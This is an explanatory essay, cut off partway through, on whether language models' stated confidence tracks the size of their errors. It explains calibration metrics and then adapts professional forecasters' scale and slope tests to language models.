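# Does a language model's stated confidence track the size of its errors?

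## What stated confidence is and what average calibration hides

Stated confidence is the probability a language model gives that its answer is right. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A user who asks for a date, a diagnosis or a forecast can also ask how sure the model is, and current models readily reply with a number such as 85%. The number is useful if it helps the user decide which answers to check. Researchers have mostly judged it by whether average confidence over a large set of questions matches the share of right answers.

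Good average calibration on one set of questions does not show how stated confidence will change when errors grow because the questions get harder, the facts have changed since training or the inputs look unfamiliar. Confidence can fall along with accuracy, which is what a user needs. It can stay the same, so that more of the answers given with 85% confidence are wrong. It can also rise, which leads the user to trust the model most on the questions it is most likely to get wrong.

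### Ways to get a confidence out of a model

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample exchange from LifeEval, its test built on US life tables. The prompt asks how old an American man who has lived at least 25 years will be when he dies, and how certain the model is that its guess is within 5 years of the truth. The sample reply is 78, with a confidence of 0.35. Much of the literature calls this stated number verbalized confidence. It tends to be round. On LifeEval, ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their replies, and models that reason at length before answering did so in 61%.

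A second source is the token probability. Before writing each token, which is a word or piece of a word, a model computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) takes these probabilities for the option letters of multiple-choice exam questions, rescales them to sum to one, and uses the largest as the confidence. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, that confidence was above 0.99 on 69% of the English questions, and the model got only 66% of those right.

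Open questions have no option letters, so in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) first had the model answer the question (for example, that George Washington was the first US president). They then showed the model its answer as a proposal, asked whether the proposal was true or false, and measured the probability it assigned to "True".

Token probabilities have two known weaknesses. First, they partly reflect how natural the wording is. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", which is false even though each word follows naturally from the one before. Second, if the model has just ended its written reasoning with "the answer should be C", that phrase almost determines the probability of the letter C, however good or bad the reasoning was. Michael and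 colleagues ran into this problem in their own comparison.

One can also ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Xiong and colleagues write this as

$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}\}$$

where $\tilde{Y}$ is the answer under judgement and $\hat{Y}_1,\dots,\hat{Y}_M$ are the repeated answers. If four of five repeats match it, the confidence is 0.8. This needs no access to the model's internals, but the cost grows with every repeat.

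A model can state its uncertainty about a quantity as a numerical range, where a wider range means more uncertainty. When Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked GPT-5.1 for the population of Montreal in 2027, the model gave about 4.76 million for the metropolitan area and, unprompted, a plausible range of 4.52 to 4.96 million, with no probability attached. In the benchmark itself, they ask for 90% ranges, which lets them check coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the ranges. Coverage should be 90%, but it is not enough on its own, because a range from minus infinity to plus infinity always contains the true value.

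These measures can disagree about the same answer, and which of them tracks errors best is an empirical matter.

### Calibration, ECE and AUROC

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, stress that calibration is a property of groups of answers. A single answer given at 80% is either right or wrong, and neither outcome shows that 80% was a mistake.

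The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$, and $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. An ECE of 0.09 means that confidence differs from accuracy by nine percentage points on average across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. ECE depends on how the answers are binned. Mariya uses 15 bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues use 10 with equal numbers of answers, and Michael and colleagues use 10 of equal width plus one for answers given at exactly 100%. Brom and Weigang note that ECE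 is also too high when there are few answers per bin. Small differences in ECE between papers therefore mean little.

ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so Michael and colleagues subtract accuracy from mean confidence and call the result overconfidence. The eleven models they tested were released in 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by nine points.

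AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so subtracting 30 points from all of them would not change it but could change ECE a great deal.

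The Brier score combines both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

### Two kinds of question and one number

Suppose a model answers 95% of the questions correctly in the easy half of a test and 65% in the hard half, so its overall accuracy is 80%. If it states 80% confidence in every answer, all the answers fall in one bin where confidence equals accuracy, and ECE is zero. But AUROC is 0.5, because the stated confidence doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong, so a user can't use it to decide which ones to check.

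A second model with the same accuracy might state 95% confidence on the easy questions and 65% on the hard ones. Its ECE would also be zero, but its AUROC would be about 0.73 and its Brier score would be 0.14, compared with 0.16 for the constant model.

If the mix of questions changes so that only one in five is easy, accuracy falls to 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 65% = 71%, although neither model has changed. The constant model still states 80%, so it is now overconfident by 9 percentage points. Its perfect ECE on the first test did not show that this could happen.

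| Share of easy questions | Accuracy | Constant model: confidence | Constant model: ECE | Second model: mean confidence | Second model: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 80% | 0 |
| 20% | 71% | 80% | 0.09 | 71% | 0 |
| 80% | 89% | 80% | 0.09 | 89% | 0 |

When most questions are easy, the constant model is nine points underconfident. Psychologists call overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the hard-easy effect. It appears here simply because the model states the same confidence regardless of difficulty.

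Always stating the base rate is perfectly calibrated but uninformative, as *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) points out. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about a system that guesses between two options and always reports 50%. Real models come close to this. When Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4 reason step by step through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it stated 100% confidence in every answer and got 93.6% right. Its ECE was 0.064, which looks excellent but comes entirely from its high accuracy.

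Correcting confidences after the fact can produce the same pattern. Mariya applied temperature scaling to Jais-adapted-7B-chat, a small model extended for Arabic. This method divides the model's scores for the options by a single number fitted on held-out questions. Judged by ECE alone, the correction worked on the Arabic questions, where ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.04. But the corrected confidences had collapsed towards the model's accuracy of 31%, with 98% of the test questions in two neighbouring bins, and AUROC was only 0.58.

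### The level of confidence and its movement

The example shows the difference between two things that people tend to conflate when they call a model "overconfident". The level is how high confidence is relative to accuracy, averaged over a set of questions. The movement is how much confidence changes when accuracy changes. The constant model has a perfect level on the first test but no movement.

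A model's confidence can move in the wrong direction even when its average confidence matches its accuracy. A third model states 75% on the easy questions and 85% on the hard ones. In the even mix, its mean confidence is 80%, equal to its accuracy, so the simple overconfidence measure is zero. When only one question in five is easy, its mean confidence rises to 83% while its accuracy falls to 71%. ECE on the even mix would be 0.20 if the two confidences fall into different bins. If they share a bin, the errors cancel and ECE is zero.

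The reverse case is easier to correct. A model whose stated confidence is always ten points above its accuracy is overconfident on average, but its confidence tracks every change in accuracy. A user who knows about the gap can subtract ten points, and the correction still works when the questions get harder. No such correction works for a model that always states 80%, because its confidence stays the same when its accuracy changes.

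So a report that a model is overconfident by nine points doesn't show whether its confidence tracks the size of its errors. Answering that requires measuring how much confidence changes between at least two conditions with different error rates. Economists have long asked this kind of question about professional forecasters. Michael and colleagues found that the stated confidence of eleven language models changed less with difficulty than their accuracy did, which puts these models somewhere between the constant model and the second one.

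### Calibration within groups

Conditional calibration is the stricter requirement that confidence match accuracy within each subject, period or type of input. The constant model fails this requirement because its confidence is 15 points too low on easy questions and 15 points too high on hard ones, and the two errors cancel in the average. A model that met the requirement would stay calibrated under any new mix of the same types of question. It could become miscalibrated if a new type appeared, or if its accuracy fell within a type, as happens when facts change.

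*Multicalibration* is the name for calibration within many groups at once. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proposed it as a protection against discrimination in predictions about individuals, such as whether someone will repay a loan, and showed that a predictor can meet it approximately for any collection of sufficiently large groups. Somebody has to name the groups first, however. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, tried to find them from the data. They define the local error at an input $x$ as

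$$\delta(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y - f(X) \mid X = x\,]$$

where $f$ is the confidence and $Y$ is 1 for a correct outcome and 0 otherwise. A negative value means local overconfidence. One right or wrong answer says almost nothing about $\delta(x)$, so they trained a second network to place inputs with similar calibration errors near each other, and averaged over neighbours.

They ran this on twelve models and four benchmarks, 48 pairs in all. Some models were overconfident almost uniformly, while others were overconfident in some large regions and underconfident in others. In 18 pairs, the calibration error in the worst region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06, and that region held on average 41% of the test cases. However, these were base models, which have not been trained to be chat assistants, and the confidences were not percentages stated in words.

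### Where the subject came from

Concern about how confidence behaves when data differ from the training data predates chatbots. Ovadia and colleagues tested classifiers of images, text and online advertisements on increasingly altered data, including photographs with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. They wrote that uncertainty should ideally grow as accuracy falls. For every method they tried, both accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates declined as the data shifted further. Temperature scaling gave good calibration on familiar data, but calibration worsened as the distortions grew. Digit classifiers mostly gave high-confidence predictions even for pictures from an entirely different dataset.

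Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, tested language models of up to 52 billion parameters and found good calibration on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. When models were trained only on trivia, their predictions still helped to separate the arithmetic and programming questions they could answer from those they couldn't. But the predictions were often poorly calibrated on those subjects, mostly showing too little confidence rather than too much.

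Both of the 2023 studies asked models to state their confidence, partly because users often couldn't see the token probabilities of commercial chat models. Tian and colleagues found that percentages stated by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude were often better calibrated than probabilities estimated from ten repeated answers. Xiong and colleagues found that stated values clustered between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and that even GPT-4, the best of their models, reached an average AUROC of only 0.63 over eight datasets.

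Newer models have replaced all of these, and the results from 2026 are mixed. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that when the newest commercial models judge other texts, their verdicts agree better with their stated confidence than those of earlier generations. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the most accurate of fifteen models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, and five of the fifteen had worse Brier scores than a calibrated random guesser. The old clustering also persists. In the question-answering audit *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. Its stated confidence averaged about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 stated confidence below 90% more often.

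## Professional forecasters and the match between uncertainty and error

Economists have decades of records in which people put numbers on their own uncertainty. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters began in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run it since the early 1990s. Every quarter, forecasters anonymously submit their single best guesses, called point forecasts, and probabilities for output growth and inflation in the current year and the next. About 50 took part at the peak, during the recession of 2008–09, and about 30 in 2022. The government later publishes the true figures, so researchers can check whether the forecasters made larger errors when they said they were less sure.

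Bassetti, Casarin and Del Negro (2022), in *A Bayesian Approach for Inference on Probabilistic Surveys*, ran this check on the surveys from 1982 to 2022. Two of their tests can be adapted to language models.

### From probabilities to a mean and a variance

The survey form divides the possible outcomes into ranges, such as below 0%, 0 to 1% and 1 to 2%, and each forecaster assigns them probabilities that add up to 100%. *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post by Del Negro on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that in May 2024 the average forecaster put a 40% probability on core inflation in 2024 being between 2.5% and 2.9%. Each forecaster's probabilities imply a mean, which is the centre of the forecast, and a standard deviation, which is the forecaster's stated uncertainty in percentage points.

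Working out the mean and variance takes some guesswork because the answers are coarse. Almost everyone rounds their probabilities. Many forecasters leave most of the ranges empty, and it is unclear whether they consider those outcomes impossible or just unlikely. In spring 2019, one forecaster gave some probability to growth in 2020 between −2% and −1% and some to growth between 1% and 3%, but none to anything in between. The lowest and highest ranges have no outer limit. In late 2008, a forecaster who feared deflation put 80% on the lowest range for 2009, which reveals very little about how far they thought prices might fall. Before 1992, up to 90% of forecasters used at least one open-ended range for inflation, compared with about 20% on average since then. The survey's managers have also changed the ranges several times, and some recent ranges for growth are as wide as six percentage points.

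*A Bayesian Approach for Inference on Probabilistic Surveys* (Del Negro, Casarin and Bassetti, 2022) mentions that the Atlanta Fed's survey of firms sets only the number of ranges and lets each respondent choose the boundaries. This is the April 2022 draft of the same paper, with the authors in a different order.

Researchers have usually dealt with coarse answers by fitting a standard curve, most often a normal or beta distribution, to each forecaster's probabilities separately. The beta distribution has fixed end points, so it assigns zero probability to any outer range the forecaster left empty. Bassetti and colleagues instead treat the reported probabilities as a noisy version of what the forecaster believes. They model the underlying belief as a mixture of two normal distributions and estimate it partly from the answers of similar forecasters. For a panel of 30, the model's prior expected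 number of forecaster types is roughly four.

The choice of method has a large effect on how much overconfidence is measured. At long horizons, Bassetti and colleagues find about half as much as the beta distribution would give on the same answers. They also cite Glas and Hartmann (2022), who found that only forecasters who round tend to understate their uncertainty. So some of the apparent overconfidence may come from how people fill in the form.

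### The scale test and the slope test

Let $y_t$ be growth or inflation in year $t$. Forecaster $i$ predicts it $q$ quarters ahead with mean $m_{i}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{i}$ (both also depend on $t$ and $q$). Dividing the error by the stated standard deviation gives the standardised error:

$$\eta_{i} = \frac{y_t - m_{i}}{\sigma_{i}}$$

An error of two points from someone who stated a standard deviation of one gives $\eta = 2$. The scale test is a check whether the square of this quantity equals 1 on average:

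$$\mathbb{E}[\eta_{i}^2] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(y_t - m_{i})^2}{\sigma_{i}^2}\right] = 1$$

An average above 1 means the errors were larger than the forecasters expected, so they were overconfident, and an average below 1 means they were underconfident. Because the ratio uses squares, a value of 4 means typical errors were twice the stated standard deviation.

For the second test, take logarithms of the absolute error. Since the error is $\sigma_i$ times $\eta_i$,

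$$\ln|y_t - m_{i}| = \ln\sigma_{i} + \ln|\eta_{i}|$$

This suggests a regression of the log error on the log of stated uncertainty:

$$\ln|y_t - m_{i}| = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\sigma_{i} + \varepsilon_{i}$$

Bassetti and colleagues call this the variation test. It estimates $\beta_1$, the slope of error on uncertainty, which should be 1. With a slope of 1, errors are 50% larger when stated uncertainty is 50% larger. With a slope of 0.5, they are about 22% larger, and with a slope of 0, the size of the error is unrelated to stated uncertainty.

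Both predictions follow from rational expectations, the assumption that a forecaster's stated distribution is the correct one given what the forecaster knows. A variance is the expected squared distance from the mean, so if the distribution is correct, the expected squared error is $\sigma_i^2$. Dividing by $\sigma_i^2$ gives 1 for every forecast, and so also for the average. The slope equals 1 under a slightly stronger condition, that the standardised errors have the same distribution whether stated uncertainty is high or low, so that $\ln|\eta_i|$ is unrelated to $\ln\sigma_i$.

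Rational forecasters can state different levels of uncertainty. Bassetti and colleagues test a version of the theory called noisy rational expectations, in which each forecaster sees some public and some private information about the economy. A forecaster with better private information can rightly be more confident than the others, and everyone can become less confident when a crisis starts. But the size of their errors has to vary in the same proportion as their stated uncertainty.

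The scale test measures the overall level of stated uncertainty, and the slope test measures whether that uncertainty changes with the typical size of the errors, so a forecaster can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose errors in growth forecasts have a standard deviation of one point in calm years and two points in turbulent years, and the two kinds of year are equally common. A forecaster who states 0.5 in calm years and 1 in turbulent years has a scale ratio of 4 and a slope of 1. Another forecaster, who states 1.25 half the time and 2.5 the other half regardless of the kind of year, has a scale ratio of exactly 1 and a slope of 0.

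### Results at different horizons

The survey covers the current and the following year, so each outcome is forecast eight times. The first forecast is made in the first quarter of the previous year, eight quarters ahead by the survey's count, and the last is made in the fourth quarter of the year being forecast.

For forecasts of growth nearly two years ahead, Del Negro and colleagues found a scale ratio of about 3, which means typical errors were about 1.7 times as large as the forecasters' stated standard deviations. The slope was about 0, so forecasters who stated more uncertainty than others, or more than they had before, did not make larger errors.

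As the year in question approaches, the slope for growth rises towards 1 and the scale ratio falls below 1, which means that forecasters overstate their uncertainty. Inflation shows a similar but smaller change. Its slope is well below 1 at long horizons, though mostly positive, and it also approaches 1.

Del Negro gave updated estimates in September 2024. The blog post on overconfidence covers the scale test, and its companion, Liberty Street Economics' *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?* (2024), covers the slope test.

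| | April 2022 draft | September 2024 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | 1982–2021 | 1982–2022 |
| Scale ratio for growth, long horizons | About 3 | 2 to 4; clearly above 1 only at seven and eight quarters |
| Scale ratio for inflation, long horizons | Clearly above 1 at six to eight quarters | 2 to 4, but compatible with 1 |
| Scale ratio, short horizons | Below 1 under three quarters; about 0.5 for inflation | Below 1 under four quarters; for inflation compatible with 1 |
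| Slope for growth, long horizons | No significant relation beyond a year | Small and compatible with 0 beyond five quarters |
| Slope for inflation, long horizons | About 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Slope, short horizons | Compatible with 1 at one quarter | Compatible with 1 at three quarters or less |

The draft and the later estimates differ mainly on inflation. In the draft, forecasters were clearly overconfident about inflation at long horizons. In the later estimates, the ratio is at least as far from 1, but the margin of error is too wide to rule out a ratio of 1. The newer sample adds 2022, when inflation was far higher than most forecasters had expected. The later estimates also use standard errors that allow for all forecasters being wrong together, and the revised paper changed some assumptions about rounding. According to Liberty Street Economics, the degree of overconfidence at long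 horizons depends on the sample, especially for inflation.

The slope results are steadier. They hold without the Covid period, and also when Bassetti and colleagues give less weight to forecasters whose stated uncertainty is hard to estimate from their answers. The second check matters because noise in the measured uncertainty would pull the slope towards 0 even if forecasters were rational.

Bassetti and colleagues suggest two reasons why the horizon makes such a difference. Forecasters may use models that are partly wrong and not allow for this when they state their uncertainty, which creates a bias that grows with the horizon. The paper also points to a small survey by the Philadelphia Fed, in which the forecasters reported relying more on models for the near future and more on judgment for the distant one. The data don't directly test either explanation.

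### Whom to trust and when to trust them

The slope mixes a comparison between forecasters with a comparison between periods. The first tests whether more confident people are more accurate, and the second tests whether the same people's errors grow when they become less sure. A user of forecasts needs the first to decide whom to listen to and the second to decide when to be careful.

Economists separate the two with fixed effects, which are extra constants in the regression:

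$$\ln|y_t - m_{i}| = a_i + \tau_t + \beta_1 \ln\sigma_{i} + \varepsilon_{i}$$

The time effect $\tau_t$ absorbs everything that makes a given year hard or easy for all forecasters to predict, such as a recession or the pandemic. With time effects alone, the slope is estimated only from differences between forecasters predicting the same thing at the same time. The forecaster effect $a_i$ absorbs each person's permanent traits, including general skill and a habit of stating wide or narrow distributions, so a model with only forecaster effects estimates the slope from each person's changes over time.

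With time effects included, more confident forecasters were no more accurate about growth at long horizons. At short horizons, the 2024 estimates show a positive relation between uncertainty and error that is somewhat weaker than one-to-one, while the 2022 draft generally found no relation even at short horizons. For inflation, the slope was far below 1 at longer horizons and close to 1 in the last quarter or two.

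After controlling for differences between forecasters, changes in a person's stated uncertainty were unrelated to accuracy for forecasts made more than a year ahead. For forecasts made in the last few quarters before the outcome, they matched changes in error size about one-to-one. Liberty Street Economics concludes that professional forecasters can't predict how uncertain the future will be but judge present uncertainty well.

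Forecasters' average stated uncertainty about growth did not rise before recessions, even in forecasts for the current year, except in the Covid crisis. When the pandemic struck, average uncertainty about current-year growth tripled. Stated uncertainty about inflation rose little between 2020 and 2022, although most forecasters raised their inflation forecasts sharply.

Differences between forecasters were much larger than any of these movements, except during the pandemic. The least uncertain forecasters stated standard deviations below one percentage point in nearly every year, and the most uncertain often stated more than two. These differences persist, although individual forecasters revise their stated uncertainty and often swap places in the ranking.

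### Point forecasts and the last few quarters

In an earlier paper, *Forecast uncertainty—ex Ante and ex Post*, Clements (2014) used the same US survey and also found that forecasters are overconfident a year or more ahead and underconfident at shorter horizons. But he found little evidence of a link between a forecaster's accuracy and their stated uncertainty at any horizon, even short ones.

*Subjective and Ex Post Forecast Uncertainty* (Clements, 2012), the working paper behind the article, covers surveys from 1981 to 2010. Clements ranked forecasters by their average stated uncertainty and by their average error, adjusting both for the difficulty of the years in which each person took part. The two rankings showed little sign of a positive relation for growth or inflation. For inflation at long horizons, they showed some sign of a negative relation, meaning that forecasters who stated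 more uncertainty were, if anything, more accurate.

The two studies measure errors differently, which seems to explain much of their disagreement. Clements measured errors from the point forecasts. Bassetti and colleagues measured them from the means of the probability distributions, because the theory links the variance to the mean. When they used point forecasts instead, the relation between stated uncertainty and error disappeared at short horizons.

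This weakens the favourable result for the last few quarters. At short horizons the point forecasts are clearly more accurate than the means of the forecasters' distributions. That should not happen if the distributions are rational, because no other prediction should have a smaller expected squared error than the mean of a correct distribution. So forecasters' stated uncertainty tracks the errors of the mean, which is not their best prediction. This may be because some forecasters fill in the probabilities carelessly, though that is conjecture. Careless distributions would tend to be both too wide and centred in the wrong place, which alone would produce a positive slope. For someone who reads the point forecast and wants to know how far to trust it, Clements's result is more relevant.

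Clements also offers an explanation of why forecasters overstate their uncertainty late in the year. Annual growth compares the average level of output in one year with the average level in the year before. It is therefore approximately a weighted sum of seven quarterly growth rates, with weights of ¼, ½, ¾, 1, ¾, ½ and ¼. The largest weight falls on the first quarter of the year being forecast. If quarterly growth rates are independent and each has variance $\sigma_q^2$, the variance of the annual forecast $h$ quarters ahead is

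$$\sigma_h^2 = \sigma_q^2 \sum_{j=0}^{h-1} w_j^2$$

where $w_0$ belongs to the last quarter of the year, $w_1$ to the one before it, and so on. With eight quarters to go, all the weights count. In the first quarter of the year itself, the standard deviation is still 83% of its starting value. It is 56% in the second quarter, once the first quarter's growth is known, and only 15% in the fourth.

Actual errors shrank about this fast, to 18% of their starting size for growth and 25% for inflation, but stated uncertainty fell much less. In the fourth quarter, forecasters' average stated uncertainty about inflation was two and a half times the actual errors of the average forecast. Ranges centred on the point forecasts and built to contain the outcome half the time contained it 90% of the time. Clements suggests that forecasters may not realise how much of the annual figure is already settled.

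He then dropped the surveys from 2007 onwards to check whether the financial crisis was behind his results. The errors for growth at long horizons became much smaller, but the average stated uncertainty hardly changed. The forecasters had therefore barely adjusted it when they entered an exceptionally difficult period.

### Evidence from the euro area

The European Central Bank has run a similar survey since 1999. *The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction* (Rich and Tracy, 2017) used its forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment one year ahead. On average, about 50 forecasters answered each round. Because the horizon is fixed, changes in uncertainty can't come from the target year getting closer, as they can in the US survey.

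They found that accuracy varied mostly between periods, with some periods hard for everyone. Stated uncertainty depended strongly on who was answering, because some people always state wide distributions and others always state narrow ones. It therefore can't do much to predict the size of errors.

Rich and Tracy found that, after allowing for difficulty shared by all forecasters, those with higher stated uncertainty had less accurate probability distributions but not less accurate point forecasts. The US data show the same split. The link between uncertainty and less accurate distributions may be partly automatic, since scores for a whole distribution usually depend on its width as well as its centre. A forecaster's disagreement with the others was a better guide to accuracy than the forecaster's stated uncertainty.

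In *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty*, Vansteenberghe (2026) used the European survey up to 2026, including the period of high inflation after the pandemic. He related the average stated variance to the distance between expected inflation and the central bank's 2% target, but didn't run the scale or slope test. The variance rose by 0.86 for each percentage point by which expected inflation exceeded 2%, but didn't change with the distance below 2%. He estimates that an average forecaster who expects 2% inflation states a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, and one who expects 4% states about 1.4.

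Inflation also became harder to predict when it was above the target. The variance of the surprises, converted to the same horizon and units, rose by about 1.5 for each percentage point above it. Forecasters widened their distributions by roughly half to two-thirds of what the outcomes justified. Vansteenberghe describes this as a rough estimate, partly because so many forecasters put their probability in the open-ended top range in 2022 and 2023 that their variance is hard to measure.

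The slope test used by Bassetti and colleagues measures how errors change with stated uncertainty. Vansteenberghe works in the opposite direction, taking a condition in which errors are known to grow, forecasters' own expectation of high inflation, and examining how far their stated uncertainty rises with it. He finds that it rises, but not enough. Forecasters were already aware of this condition, and they may find it easier to widen a forecast for a reason they know about than to anticipate a crisis two years away.

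Vansteenberghe finds that human forecasters' stated variance in the US survey has become less responsive to expected inflation. When expected inflation was between 2% and 4.5%, the variance rose by about 0.49 per percentage point of expected inflation before 1992 and has risen by 0.11 since.

### The limits of a survey without experimental control

These surveys record experienced forecasters' predictions of important outcomes through several recessions, a financial crisis and a pandemic. They can be used to test whether stated uncertainty helped predict errors under real conditions. In the United States, it did not help predict errors in forecasts of growth more than a year ahead.

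They are much weaker evidence about the reasons. Suppose that nobody can tell two years in advance whether a year will be turbulent. Then the best a forecaster can do is state the same fairly wide distribution every time. A slope near 0 shows that the changes and differences in forecasters' stated uncertainty carried no information about the size of their errors, but it doesn't prove that they missed warning signs, because there may have been none to find.

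The forecast horizon is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. As the target year approaches, forecasters learn some of the quarterly figures and rely more on their models. The width of the survey's ranges also matters more because less uncertainty remains. Any of these could contribute to the change in the slope.

There is also less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. Dozens of forecasters predict the same figure, and a shock such as the pandemic affects all their errors at once. Forty years of surveys cover only about forty annual outcomes for growth and forty for inflation.

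The most basic problem is that a single error is a poor measure of how uncertain the situation was. If errors follow a normal distribution, about a third of them are larger than the standard deviation, and about one in twelve is less than a tenth of it. A forecaster can therefore be nearly right in a chaotic year by luck. This luck doesn't bias the slope test, because the error is the dependent variable in the regression, but it does make the estimate less precise.

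The randomness of single errors would greatly distort the reverse regression, of stated uncertainty on the size of the error. Imagine that the true standard deviation is one point in half of all years and two points in the other half, and that a forecaster always states it correctly. With normally distributed errors, regressing the log of stated uncertainty on the log of single errors would still give a slope of only about 0.09.

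To measure how much stated uncertainty responds to difficulty, researchers need to know the error rate, and estimating it takes many questions of the same known difficulty. They can check economic forecasts against only one outcome a year, but they can test a language model on thousands of questions already sorted by difficulty.

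## How to run the forecasters' tests on a language model

Bassetti and colleagues developed the scale and slope tests for people's numerical forecasts. The numerical version below is their regression with a language model as the forecaster. The version for right-or-wrong answers, the use of two slopes together and the design for a deployed system are adapted here from standard statistical methods.

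### Answers that are numbers

Suppose a model answers a question with a number and a 90% range. For a normal distribution, that range is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so dividing its width by 3.29 gives the stated standard deviation σ. Dividing by 3.29 affects the scale test but not the slope, because multiplying every σ by the same constant doesn't change the differences in ln σ. For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, such as populations and prices, it is better to first take logarithms of the answer, both ends of the range and the true value.

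If the stated σ is correct and the errors are normal, the standardised error in the economists' regression is a standard normal variable z. The slope is then 1, and the intercept and the scatter around the line come from ln|z|:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ln|z|] = -\tfrac{1}{2}(0.577 + \ln 2) \approx -0.635, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\ln|z|) = \frac{\pi^2}{8} \approx 1.23$$

If a model always states half the correct σ, the intercept rises by ln 2 to about 0.06. The intercept is a poor measure of overconfidence, though, because it also depends on the shape of the errors. With heavy-tailed errors (a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, rescaled to the right variance), it would be −0.85 for a model whose σ is correct. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (Pernot, 2023) includes a synthetic dataset of this kind, which is well calibrated but should fail any test that, unlike the scale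 test, assumes normal errors.

The variance of 1.23 is large compared with the differences in σ that one can expect between questions. Suppose ln σ has a standard deviation of 0.5, so that about two-thirds of the questions have a σ within a factor of 1.65 of the middle value. Even a perfect forecaster then reaches a correlation between ln σ and ln|error| of only

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.25 + 1.23}} \approx 0.41$$

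The standard error of the slope with n independent questions is √1.23 / (0.5√n), or about 2.2/√n. A standard error of 0.1 requires roughly 500 questions. With 40 questions, about the number of annual outcomes the economists have for growth, it would be 0.35, which is too large to reliably tell a slope of 1 from a slope of 0.5.

Some answers will be exactly right, for example when the model recalls a date. Their error is zero, so its logarithm is undefined. Dropping these answers would bias the slope downwards, because exact answers are most common where σ is small. A Poisson regression of the squared error on ln σ² can include them, and its ideal slope is also 1.

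### Why a low correlation can be a good result

Weather forecasters found the same limit decades ago. They run a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions and use the spread of the results as their stated uncertainty. In *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, Grimit and Mass simulated perfect ensembles in which the logarithm of the spread is normally distributed. However much the spread varied, its correlation with the absolute error could not exceed √(2/π), about 0.80. They report that the standard deviation of the log spread in real ensembles is typically between 0.3 and 0.5. At those values, the maximum correlation is 0.36 to 0.53.

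The highest correlation that a perfect forecast can reach between spread and error depends on how much the spread varies. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, argue that the correlation should be higher in places where the spread changes more from day to day, and they found this pattern in operational forecasts. A correlation of 0.4 between a language model's stated uncertainty and its errors could therefore come from a perfectly calibrated model on questions of similar difficulty, or from a mediocre one on questions that range from trivial to impossible. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) recommends comparing the correlation with its theoretical limit. The slope is easier to interpret because its ideal value is 1 for both sets of questions.

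Pernot makes a related objection to comparing the ranking of answers by error with their ranking by uncertainty. Answers with small uncertainties should have small errors, but answers with large uncertainties can also have small errors by chance.

### Ranges with the right coverage and random widths

When a model gives numerical ranges, the usual check is coverage. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) shows that coverage can be perfect even when the widths of the ranges are random. In its example, the true values follow a standard normal distribution. For each true value, the forecaster draws an unrelated number from the same distribution, drops its sign and uses it as the scale of a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails. The ratio of two independent standard normal variables has a Cauchy distribution,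 so the forecaster's 90% ranges contain 90% of the true values and its 50% ranges contain half of them, even though the widths carry no information about the errors.

Levi and colleagues propose a stricter condition. Among all predictions with the same stated variance, the average squared error should equal that variance:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\mu(x)-y)^2 \mid \sigma(x)^2 = \sigma^2\right] = \sigma^2 \quad \text{for every } \sigma$$

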